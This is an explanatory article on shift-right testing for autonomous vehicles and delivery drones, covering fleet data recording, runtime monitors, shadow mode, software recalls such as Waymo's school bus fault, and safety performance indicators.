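# Shift-right for autonomous systems: monitoring deployed fleets and correcting faults quickly

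## What shift-right means and why testing before release is not enough

Shift-right is the practice of continuing to test a system after its release. Engineers monitor how it behaves in service, collect data from the copies in use and correct the faults they find. The name comes from software engineering, where a project plan runs from left to right, from design to daily operation. Autonomous systems are machines, such as driverless taxis and delivery drones, that choose their own actions with nobody at the controls. For these systems, shift-right covers every step from noticing the first odd event to confirming that a repair has worked. Companies do this in addition to testing before release, because that testing misses some faults, however long it lasts.

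### From early testing to testing in production

Shift-left, the older term, means moving testing earlier in development so that engineers find faults before release. Larry Smith, a tester at the computer maker Compaq, introduced it in *Shift-Left Testing* (2001). Developers at the time usually handed code to testers only after assembling a build. Smith instead joined a team that was replacing the login system of the Tru64 Unix operating system while its specification was still in draft, wrote the tests alongside the code, and asked for extra log messages to make the new code easy to check. Fixes that used to take days took minutes, because Smith could walk over to the programmer and run the failing test on the spot. Smith concluded that "bugs are cheap when caught young", but also conceded that hardly any company could afford to test every combination of hardware it had to support, so "we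 know we are going to ship untested code."

Shift-right deals with the faults that testing before release misses. By 2012, a trade magazine article, AgileConnection's *Turning Quality on Its Head*, had raised the possibility that moving towards late testing could improve quality even further. *If you can't 'shift-left' any further, try 'shift-right' software deployment practices* (English, 2021) traces the practice to cloud computing and to DevOps, in which programmers and the staff who run the servers work closely together and release changes quickly. A company that runs its program on servers it controls can see errors as they happen and can usually restore the previous version within minutes.

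According to Microsoft's guide *Shift right to test in production*, a test copy of a service never fully matches the real one, with its real customers and shifting demand, and the infrastructure under an application keeps changing even when the application does not. Microsoft's training course *Explore shift-right testing* adds that connections to outside systems are hard to simulate. So teams monitor the live service, release a change to a few users before the rest (a staged rollout), and compare versions on live traffic. They also break a component on purpose to see whether its backup takes over (fault injection). Machine learning, which trains software on examples and underlies most autonomous systems, has been slower to adopt this approach. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), machine learning models are still tested mostly before deployment, and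 studies of faults and changing data tend to set the list of possible failures at design time.

### When the product is a vehicle or a drone

Microsoft gives the example of a bug that stops shoppers from completing a purchase and is caught while fewer than 1 per cent of customers have the new version. The shop loses some sales and restores the old version. A fault in a driverless car can injure its passengers, or a pedestrian who never agreed to take part in a test, and restoring the old software does not undo the injury. This is why people have long argued over how much testing a company may leave until after release.

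The machine may also be out of contact when its makers most need to reach it. In October 2025 an Amazon delivery drone struck a construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, and a second drone hit the same crane while the crane's operator was looking into the first impact. Both drones' batteries caught fire. According to investigators' preliminary reports, cited in FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the second drone descended from about 200 feet to 60 feet before it lost contact. Contact may have ended before the collision or because of it.

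Even switching off, the standard emergency measure for a web service, can cause problems on the road. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis run by Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped at the same time in Wuhan. Gioino (2026) reported that some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, and that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Local police attributed the outage to a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

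A robotaxi's automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive it without a human. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses the term only for Levels 3 to 5 of a widely used scale of automation; systems at Levels 1 and 2 only assist a human driver. *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that some of this technology needs a fully engaged driver and the most advanced forms need none. An ADS also has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it was designed to function. The engineering standard that defines the term, which ACT Research quotes, includes driving modes among those conditions. Narrowing the domain, for instance by excluding freeways, can keep cars away from the conditions that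 trigger a fault until it is repaired.

A fleet is all the vehicles that run one system under one company's oversight. They run largely the same software, so they share its faults, and if one vehicle fails in a situation, the next one to arrive will probably fail too. A US pilots' association said that two crashes into the same crane within minutes suggested a systemic problem. Shared software also means that an event on one vehicle is evidence about all of them, and that a single repair can serve the whole fleet.

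### What testing beforehand leaves behind

For *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*, Song, Engström and Runeson (2021) reviewed 45 papers, held a focus group with eight practitioners and interviewed five. They found that the unpredictable environment is one of the main obstacles to testing. Conditions combine in more ways than any test plan can cover, and driving enough test miles to prove safety statistically is too expensive. An architect in the car industry told them, "We do not expect the testing can be solved with everything known beforehand". The study is small and predates today's large robotaxi fleets, but many cases from those fleets fit its findings.

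Some situations are too rare to come up in testing. On 11 December 2023, in Phoenix, a robotaxi belonging to the US company Waymo hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the software wrongly predicted the pickup's path because the two trucks stayed out of line with each other. Waymo's cars had driven more than 10 million miles without human drivers by the time of that account, but their exposure to this fault was tiny. Exposure is the number of miles, hours or encounters in which a fault could appear, and here only encounters with badly towed vehicles counted.

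Conditions also change after testing ends. One Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo had set the confirmation rule during its early deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages, but this outage was bigger and the fleet had grown. A test of one car at one dead signal would have passed, because the problem was the number of cars asking at once.

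Companies also keep replacing the software, and a change can cause a regression, which is a fault in behaviour that used to work. Waymo's school bus fault is a clear example. Its cars have long had a feature that moves them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend. Waymo told the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that, after this change, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known event followed on 22 September. No collision resulted.

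Testing before release catches regressions, but only those that appear in the situations testers stage. In December 2024, two Amazon drones crashed because of false altitude readings while the company was trying out a software upgrade at its test range in Oregon, which is the right place for such a fault to appear. To expose the school bus fault, testers needed the new prediction method, the old courtesy feature and a stopped bus in the same scene.

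### The loop from first event to confirmed repair

Each fault that gets past the tests has to be handled in service through the same sequence of seven steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Record | What the sensors, the software and remote staff observe during operation | Saved stretches of data, with time, place and software version |
| Detect | Those data, plus complaints, police citations and crash reports | A suspected fault, with example events and a rate |
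| Decide | The suspected fault and an estimate of how often it occurs and how badly it could end | A choice about restriction, urgency of repair and notice to the regulator |
| Restrict | The conditions in which the fault appears | A narrower ODD, or a parked fleet |
| Repair | The recorded events and the engineers' finding about the cause | A changed system that has passed its tests, and new tests for the future |
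| Release | The tested change | Updated vehicles, and a list of which version each one runs |
| Check | Field data and exposure since the release | Evidence that the fault has gone, or a reopened case |

Amazon had tested its MK30 delivery drone for 908 hours over 5,166 flights and had designed it for the dust it expected in the Phoenix area. Deliveries there nevertheless showed that dust could sometimes disturb an altitude sensor. No flight in service had come to harm, but Amazon judged the risk of a false reading worth acting on. It halted the whole fleet in January 2025, modified and retested the drones, and resumed deliveries in April after obtaining approval from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator.

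The steps do not always follow the order in the table. A company may restrict operation before it knows the cause, or not restrict it at all, as when Waymo kept its taxi service running while it corrected the towed-truck fault. Sources also divide the work differently. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) divides it into operational monitoring, incident handling and field update, and uses the results of monitoring to revise the system's requirements and test cases. A defence research paper, *White paper* (2026), likewise treats verification as a capability that accompanies software throughout its working life, with simulated tests before each update reaches the machines in use. Shift-right contributes to shift-left when engineers turn a fault found in service into a test that later versions must pass, as Smith recommended for ordinary bugs in 2001.

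Confirming that a repair works is much harder for a vehicle than for a website. Microsoft recommends fault injection to prove that a repair works without waiting for the next incident. Nobody can send children across a road in front of a robotaxi to test a repair, so beyond simulation and closed tracks, evidence has to accumulate from ordinary driving. A month without incidents means little if the cars met few school buses. Waymo finished installing its school bus repair on 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, and most of the reported incidents dated from after its installation, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

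Waymo had to correct its deployed cars' freeway driving twice within months. It reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that it had changed its software to recognise freeway construction zones better and had begun to resume freeway trips on 25 June 2026. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November and that Waymo issued two more recalls days later, one of them over closed freeway lanes.

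### Who owns the vehicles

A software recall is a formal notice to the regulator of a safety defect that the company corrects by changing software or operating limits. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so it doesn't have to notify owners or wait for them to bring cars to a workshop. It can look up which software each car runs, install a correction and send cars back to their depots, as it did during the San Francisco power cut. It updated all 3,067 vehicles with the school bus fault in under two weeks. For a fleet of this kind, the recall notice serves mainly as a public record. Waymo's recall for the towed-truck fault came in February 2024, weeks after the last car had received the new software.

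Faults in privately owned cars can be harder to correct. Tesla's recall over Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, covered 2,031,220 vehicles. Tesla began notifying owners in February 2024, and a year later about 98 per cent of the vehicles had the remedy. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 corrected vehicles by January 2026, which leaves almost 24,000 without it. NHTSA also opened an inquiry into the remedy itself after further crashes and its own preliminary tests. It noted Tesla's statement that part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and that a driver could readily reverse it.

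Cars sold to customers have the advantage of greater numbers. Waymo's November 2026 recalls covered its whole driverless fleet, which was 4,488 vehicles according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Two million cars can meet a rare situation far sooner than a few thousand, provided they record it and send the data back. But the maker of sold cars cannot order them all to a depot while it looks for the cause of a fault.

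## What each vehicle notices, records and sends back

An encounter with a rare situation helps engineers only if the vehicle saved the data and they can find it later. A robotaxi's sensors produce far more data than a company can store or its staff can watch, so software on the vehicle must select which moments to keep. This selection often starts with a runtime monitor, a program that checks for abnormal behavior or perception while the system is running. The monitor's alarm can make the car slow down, stop or request help from remote staff. It can also trigger the car to save the surrounding seconds of data, which does much less harm if the alarm is false.

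What a monitor can check depends on which part of the software it watches. An automated driving system works out what is around the vehicle (perception), predicts how other road users will move, plans a path and then steers along it. Engineers can write exact rules for a path, such as a speed limit, but they cannot define a pedestrian's appearance pixel by pixel, so perception software learns it from labelled examples. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes the usual indirect check on perception, which tests whether new data resemble the training data. Another option is to do the same job with two different methods and compare the answers.

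### Checks against written rules

Engineers often write rules for monitors in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how values change over time. *FixDrive* (2025) gives a very simple example, □(speed < 60). The box means "always", so the vehicle must stay below 60 km/h for the whole journey. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, give a rule about pedestrians:

G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⟹ F[0, 0.1](conf > 0.8))

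Here G means "always", ∧ means "and", ⟹ means "implies", and F[0, 0.1] means "at some moment within the next 0.1 seconds". The formula means that whenever the software classifies an object less than 30 metres away as a pedestrian, its confidence in that classification must exceed 0.8 (on a scale from 0 to 1) within 0.1 seconds.

A code generator turns the formula into a small program. For each camera image, the program reads the distance, the label and the confidence score. It keeps the last few values in memory and raises an alarm if the time runs out without a high enough score. The program reads only the perception software's inputs and outputs, so it does not depend on how the neural network works inside. In Yang and Wang's test, the program used less than 0.1 per cent of the computing time of the network it checked.

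That test used a driving simulator and a stricter version of the rule, which required the confidence score to stay above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames while a pedestrian was within 30 metres. In 100 ordinary runs the monitor raised no false alarms. Yang and Wang then added rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians to another 100 runs. The network failed the safety requirement in 31 of them without any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. In one run the car turned towards a low sun and the network lost a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor caught this because it had been following the pedestrian, who vanished from the network's output without leaving the area.

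### Unfamiliar inputs and missed objects

A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs needs a record based on the network's training data. In one method that Cheng and colleagues describe, engineers store the patterns in which the network's neurons switch on and off for the training examples. During operation, the monitor rejects a classification if the neurons produce a pattern that is not stored.

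This approach detects unfamiliar images, which are not always the ones a network gets wrong. A network may cope well with a street unlike any in its training data, then miss a half-hidden pedestrian on an ordinary one. A monitor that flags everything new also raises so many needless alarms that people stop paying attention to them. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, therefore trained a monitor to predict directly whether the detector has missed a person. Their system passes each image through both the detector and a general-purpose vision network. It converts each network's internal response into a list of 64 numbers, treats the two lists as directions in space and measures the angle between them. A small angle means that the two networks represent the image similarly. The monitor accepts the image only if the cosine of the angle is above 0.843,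 which means an angle of about 32 degrees or less.

The detector found 64.3 per cent of the people across all the test photographs, and 84.5 per cent in the photographs that the monitor accepted. The monitor's threshold was set so that it would wrongly reject 5 per cent of safe images. With three established methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs, the figure for accepted images was only about 65 per cent, hardly better than with no monitor. The new monitor picks out many of the images in which the detector has probably missed someone, though it does not find the missed people. It was much weaker on unfamiliar kinds of image. Across six of them, including sketches, cartoons and tattoos, the detector found an average of 34.2 per cent of the people in accepted images. For rain, snow and fog, the kind most relevant to driving, the figure was 71.4 per cent.

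In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) used recordings from real streets to test a monitor for a detector that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. They counted a frame as an error if the detector missed any road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. About 15 per cent of test frames were errors. The monitor summarises the detector's internal activity over four frames because a miss often develops gradually, for instance as one vehicle moves behind another.

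The monitor flagged 23.9 per cent of the good frames when set to catch half of the error frames, and 75.9 per cent when set to catch 95 per cent of them. At the second setting, fewer than one alarm in five would be correct, which is only slightly better than picking frames at random. A matched monitor that looked at single frames did worse, with a false-alarm rate of 81.8 per cent. The detector's own confidence score was no use, probably because crowded scenes contain both more objects that are easy to detect and more that are easy to miss. Yatbaz and colleagues present their monitor as a lightweight extra signal, not as a safety mechanism in its own right, which is consistent with these results.

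### Disagreement between components

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that runs several differently built perception models at once. Each model lists the objects around the car with their types, positions and orientations. A monitor compares the lists, and if one model differs from the others by more than a set threshold, the system excludes it from the combined results. A second monitor looks for objects unlike those in the training data. When it finds one, the car switches to a simpler method without machine learning, which groups lidar points into clusters and classifies them by shape, with rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. An alarm from either monitor also starts a recording. When models disagree, the recording contains the raw sensor data and the conflicting outputs, so engineers can see which model was wrong.

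Aslam and colleagues tested both monitors on a real vehicle but give no detection or false-alarm rates. The method also has limits that better engineering would only partly remove. When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If the car accepts an object when either model detects it, it will brake for more objects that are not there, and if it waits for both, it will miss more real ones. Models trained on similar data may also miss the same pedestrian, and then the monitor raises no alert because they agree.

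### A small false-alarm rate in a large fleet

Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). If each of the 4,000 vehicles drives for 10 hours a day and runs one monitor that makes 10 checks a second, the fleet makes 1.44 billion checks a day. A false alarm in 1 check per 100,000 would produce 14,400 false alarms a day, which would take 1,200 hours to review at five minutes each. With 20,000 vehicles, there would be 72,000 false alarms a day.

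The lowest false-alarm rate quoted above from Yatbaz and colleagues, 23.9 per cent, is about 24,000 times the rate in this example. Yang and Wang had no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, but they calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 per cent per run, rather than per check. Real faults are also rare, so most alarms would be false. If the fleet in this example had 100 real faults a day and the monitor caught every one, they would make up fewer than 1 in 140 alarms.

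In practice the alarms would come in clusters. One odd reflection that lasts three seconds can trigger an alarm on 30 checks in a row, and engineers can treat those as a single event. They can also program the monitor to wait until a problem has lasted for several checks, but then it can miss short faults. In one of Yang and Wang's runs, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the confidence score fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames, which could matter if the car was deciding at that moment whether to turn. Engineers can choose different settings for different uses. Needless hard braking on a clear road is dangerous, so an alarm that controls the brakes has to be right nearly every time. An alarm that only saves data can be wrong far more often, as long as the company has a way to sort the results.

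### Why a fleet cannot upload everything

Cameras and lidars both produce a lot of data. According to *AdaptAV* (2026), sending uncompressed video from a single Full HD camera at 30 frames a second requires an upload speed of about 1.4 gigabits per second. *TURBO* (2025) gives a range of 479 megabits to 1.8 gigabits per second for one camera, or 2 to 8 terabytes in ten hours, and a robotaxi has many cameras. *Been There, Scanned That* (Khalid, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a vehicle with several lidars collects 22 terabytes of lidar data in ten hours, and calls this estimate very conservative. Uploading that much data over a fast Wi-Fi connection of 1.2 gigabits per second would take about 40 hours, so a vehicle driven ten hours every day would build up a growing backlog.

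A fleet of 4,000 vehicles, each producing 22 terabytes a day, produces 88,000 terabytes a day. Khalid and colleagues calculate that storing the lidar data of just 100 vehicles in the cloud would cost more than $17 million a year. Other estimates of data volume vary widely, depending on the sensors and on what the estimates include. Aslam and colleagues give 33 gigabytes per kilometre for their own research vehicle and cite 426 gigabytes per kilometre for Waymo's. Even at the lowest of these estimates, vehicles could not send back everything they record.

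Companies therefore use triggers, which are rules that make a vehicle save or upload a stretch of data. Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, sort them by what they respond to:

- A rule-based trigger applies a simple condition to a raw signal, such as a sudden deceleration that suggests a crash.
- A semantic trigger looks for something a person could name, such as a particular kind of object in a camera image.
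- An error-based trigger fires when the system's behaviour differs from what was expected, and a runtime monitor's alarm can serve this purpose.
- A dataset-specific trigger compares a scene with the examples the company already has and gives it a higher score if it adds something new.

Most recorded driving is routine, and companies used to record large volumes and pick out the useful parts later at a data centre. Reis and colleagues argue for selecting data on the vehicle, as the data appear, because this avoids sending and storing data that nobody will use. *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes an architecture that takes the same approach and lets developers send new filter programs to the vehicles.

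The seconds before a trigger fires often contain the cause, so the vehicle has to save them as well as the seconds after. It therefore keeps recent data in a temporary store that it constantly overwrites, and copies out a clip when a trigger fires. It can upload the clip later, when it is parked at a depot with a good connection.

Compression reduces the volume further. Because robotaxis drive the same streets repeatedly, Khalid and colleagues' system can compare each lidar scan with an earlier scan of the same place and with a three-dimensional map, and store mainly the differences. It does this when the car returns to its garage, and it made two months of recordings 210 times smaller. The table shows the combined effect for lidar data, assuming each car saves twenty 30-second clips a day.

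| What the car sends | One vehicle, per day | 4,000 vehicles, per day | Upload time per vehicle at 1.2 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lidar data | 22 terabytes | 88 petabytes | about 40 hours |
| Twenty clips of 30 seconds | 367 gigabytes | 1.5 petabytes | about 40 minutes |
| The same clips, compressed 210-fold | 1.7 gigabytes | 7 terabytes | about 12 seconds |

The last row is probably optimistic, since clips of unusual events will contain more that differs from earlier scans. The compressed scans also misplace points by up to about 15 centimetres, which hardly matters for the position of a truck but could blur a small piece of debris on the road. Compressing video also trades accuracy for smaller files. *OASIS* (2026) describes a system that continually adjusts video compression according to how well the perception software performs. It reduced the data six-fold on average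 with a loss of accuracy below 1.5 per cent, although it was designed for the links between sensors and processors inside the car.

Selection can also make the data unrepresentative. *FrameScope* (2026) reports a clear drop in performance when the light changed gradually, probably because slow changes triggered too few event-based selections. Clips of unusual moments cannot show how common a fault is, so vehicles also need to send back counts of miles and encounters to measure exposure, which take up almost no space.

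### Shadow mode and requests to the fleet

In shadow mode, new software receives a vehicle's live sensor data and works out what it would do, while a human driver or the existing software controls the vehicle. Another program compares the new software's choices with what the vehicle actually does, and a large difference triggers a recording. Tesla said in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing its technology in this way during normal driving. Automotive Testing Technology International quoted the letter, which covered Tesla's testing between late 2016 and late 2017.

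Shadow mode is one stage in a cycle that Tesla calls its data engine. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tesla first trains a neural network on a starting set of examples and installs it in customers' cars in shadow mode. More than 200 triggers check for mistakes in the network's estimates of where surrounding objects are and how they are moving. Tesla's computers label the clips that come back, and engineers add new tests and retrain the network. Tesla then installs the new version in the cars, again in shadow mode. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, Tesla went through this cycle seven times for one version of Autopilot and ended up with a million ten-second videos. That is about 2,800 hours of driving, which 4,000 robotaxis would complete in less than an hour, so the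 collection was valuable because of how Tesla had chosen the clips.

Engineers can also use a fleet to find more examples of a scene that the software handles badly. Arrow's *Autonomous vehicle training & Tesla's data engine explained* describes how Tesla did this when its network mishandled a bicycle mounted on a car. Tesla had its cars search for other scenes with a bicycle on or near a car. Staff sorted the results into bicycles on the road, bicycles on the back of a car, bicycles on the roof and scenes with no bicycle, and Tesla retrained the network on them. A scene that one car encounters once in 10,000 hours of driving will turn up about four times a day in a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day.

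When the new software and a human driver differ, the software is not always wrong, since people also drive badly. More fundamentally, shadow mode shows how the software responds to situations created by someone else's driving, but little about the situations its own driving would create. If the software would have braked and the driver did not, for example, the recording cannot show how the car behind would have reacted. Ullrich and colleagues point out that moving from silent testing to real operation requires a separate safety argument, and that Tesla had not published one.

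### Errors that set off no trigger

All these methods depend on a sign of trouble that software can detect, and some errors give none. In the two failed runs that Yang and Wang's monitor missed, the network had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor's rule applied only to objects that the network had labelled as pedestrians, so these errors did not break it. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian "statue". The original monitor cannot check this rule during a drive, because the car has no independent record of which objects are pedestrians. Engineers can apply the rule to labelled recordings, or the car can approximate it with a second sensor.

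Waymo's school bus fault was a similar problem on public roads. The software wrongly planned to drive on and the vehicle followed that plan, so a monitor that compared the vehicle's movements with the plan would not have detected the fault.

In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses provided the evidence that Waymo cars were passing the buses illegally. The school district had received no reports from its bus drivers, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district checked its footage only after a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Georgia, and then found a series of violations. Education Week (2026) reported that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine more.

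Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* describes how video from the school bus cameras is reviewed. Software picks out possible violations and sends the video to a contractor, BusPatrol, whose staff remove clips that do not appear to show an offence under Texas law. The district's police make the final decision and post any citation to the registered owner. A robotaxi company handles its own data in much the same way, with a trigger followed by human review, but the bus system does not depend on the robotaxi's software detecting its own mistake. The time and place on a citation let the operator find the matching sensor data, provided the car has not overwritten it.

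Outside evidence can also contradict a company's account of its own repair. In a letter in NHTSA's investigation file, the Austin school district counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo had assured it that software updates were in place. NHTSA followed up in an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), asking whether the company had stopped driving while pupils were travelling, as the district had requested, and whether it had a suitable software fix.

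Bus cameras record violations but do not count the times Waymo's cars stopped correctly for a bus, so they cannot give a failure rate. They also cover only one kind of mistake. Police officers, passengers and other drivers report some of the others, and companies must by law report certain crashes.

Public dashcam video covers places where a fleet has never driven. *Dash2Sim* (2026) uses it to reconstruct road works, the kind of scene that led Waymo to correct its freeway driving in 2026. Its 4,244 scenes come from 17 US cities, several of which had no commercial robotaxi service gathering data. People also tend to upload unusual events, which engineers lack data on. But a single camera gives a much rougher reconstruction than a robotaxi's full set of sensors.

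### Turning recordings into usable cases

A saved clip is of little use until someone finds it and works out what happened in it. Searching by hand is impractical at the scale of a fleet. *SMc2f* (2026) notes that engineers used to write each search as a formal database query or a set of hand-made rules, and that the field is now moving to ordinary language. An engineer could type "pedestrian crossing against the signal" and get the matching scenes.

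*SearchAD* (2026) provides a test for such search tools, with more than 423,000 images and 90 categories of rare objects and scenes. People spent eight months checking all the labels. Small and distant objects remain especially hard to find, including some that matter for safety, such as debris and animals on the road.

The next step is to label each clip with what was really there, so that engineers can compare it with what the car's software perceived. Much of this work is now automatic. Dynamically Typed reported that Tesla has used very large neural networks that are too slow to run in a car, along with radar readings and human staff. A program that works on a finished recording can also use later frames to correct earlier labels. If a shape turns out to be a cyclist at second eight, the program can correct the label at second two. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes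 a similar process that ends with an automatic check of the labels.

People still have to review the difficult cases. A labelling network trained on data similar to the car's may repeat the car's mistake, such as labelling a pedestrian as a statue, and the error would then enter the training data as the correct answer. Reviewers also have to decide whether the car did anything wrong, which may depend on traffic law, as it did with the school buses. Engineers can then turn the clip into a test.

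### Privacy and who owns the data

Car owners may not want to share their journeys. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* states that owners must opt in to fleet learning, the collection of video clips to improve its software, and to analysis of images from the cabin camera. Fleet learning clips may be several megabytes, and Tesla collects them only in limited situations.

Tesla owners can request their cars' data and share it with someone else where the law gives them that right, but the recipient may not use it to develop a competing product or to compare Tesla's features with those of rivals. Tesla may refuse access if it detects misuse. It also warns that the data may not capture an entire event, so an owner who wants to find out why a car crashed may get an incomplete record.

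A robotaxi operator doesn't need a private owner's permission to record and can use the same settings on every car, but recording still raises privacy questions for passengers and people nearby. Passengers choose to ride and can read the company's terms beforehand, but the cameras also film pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars all day without their consent. Saving fewer clips and deleting the rest protects their privacy and cuts costs, but it also removes evidence that an investigator might later want.

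Operator ownership also means outsiders depend on the company for evidence. The Austin school district could count violations on its own video but could not see what Waymo's software had perceived. *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2020) proposes a partial solution. It assumes that companies would refuse to disclose detailed test results before approval, and suggests that independent assessors work mainly from simple ratings and repeat some of the tests themselves. After approval, the company would have to upload detailed driving data so that others could monitor how its vehicles behaved.

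### Recorders that the law requires

Lawmakers have long relied on a simpler device, the event data recorder, which stores a few measurements, such as speed and braking, from the moments around a crash. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extended the recording period before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the rate from 2 measurements a second to 10, so a recorder will hold about 200 readings of each value instead of about 10. The Federal Register (2026) sets out a four-year phase-in that starts on 1 September 2028, with 25 per cent of a manufacturer's applicable vehicles in the first year.

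The longer recording will help investigators determine what a car did before a crash. But if a car drives past a school bus without hitting anyone, nothing triggers the recorder to save data. Speed and braking data also leave out what the software perceived, which is usually the main question when no human was driving.

The United Nations regulations of June 2026 require vehicles to carry a data storage system for automated driving that records safety-relevant data and makes them available for oversight. Manufacturers must also keep monitoring how their vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026). The regulation on approving these vehicles is No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The law firm Sidley reported that the draft of a related global technical regulation also included a data storage system. In February 2026, the UN working group on recorders postponed its decision on crash recorders for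 automated vehicles until it had studied the overlap between the older crash recorders and the new system, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

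## Finding a problem in fleet data: indicators and statistics

One recorded mistake may be an isolated event or the first sign of a fault that every vehicle in the fleet shares. To find out which, engineers count similar events, divide by the amount of driving (the exposure) and compare the result with an earlier rate or a limit they have set. The answer depends on which events they count and how much driving the count covers.

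### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as crashes or injuries. A leading indicator counts something that tends to come before harm, such as hard braking, near misses or breaches of traffic law. Crashes matter most, but they are so rare that a fleet may drive for months before a change in its crash rate becomes visible. Data on leading indicators builds up much faster, but a company has to show that the indicators are connected with crashes.

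Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, tested this connection for human drivers. They collected hard-braking events through Android Auto, Google's system for using a phone on a car's display, and compared them with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 165,000 stretches of road in California and Virginia. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many stretches as crashes did. Stretches with more braking also had more crashes, even after the researchers allowed for road type, ramps and the number of lanes. At one place in California where traffic joining and leaving a freeway has to cross within about 100 metres, drivers had more than 80 crashes in ten years and braked hard more than 70 times as often as on the average California freeway.

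The link between braking and crash rates was much weaker in California than in Virginia (a coefficient of 0.02 against 0.23), so no single factor converts one rate into the other. The study also compares places, while a robotaxi company wants to know whether its software has become more dangerous. A new release may brake harder only because engineers changed its settings. Li and colleagues cite an earlier proposal that an indicator used in place of crashes should have similar causes to crashes and rise and fall with them. Braking hard for a plastic bag does not meet the first condition unless another car is following closely.

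Engineers often define a near miss by the time to collision, which is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) notes that counting near misses with a time to collision below some limit does not by itself give the probability of a crash. Researchers estimate that probability with extreme value theory, by fitting a curve to the closest near misses and extending it to the point of collision. One group did this with data from autonomous vehicles' own sensors in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The method works only if crashes are more extreme versions of near misses, which may not be true of a car that hits a pedestrian it never detected, because there may be no series of near misses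 beforehand.

Breaches of traffic law need less interpretation. Passing a stopped school bus is wrong whether or not a child is crossing, so each case counts as a failure.

### Safety performance indicators

A rate is useful for monitoring only if someone has decided what value would be worrying. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires companies to decide this through safety performance indicators (SPIs). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), by Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Aaron Kane, defines an SPI as a measured value with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. The safety case is the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the company has a problem to fix.

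By this definition, the share of pedestrians that one camera misses is an SPI only once it has a threshold that accounts for the other sensors. Whether a 1 per cent miss rate is acceptable depends on what those sensors detect. The smoothness of the ride counts only if the safety case relies on it.

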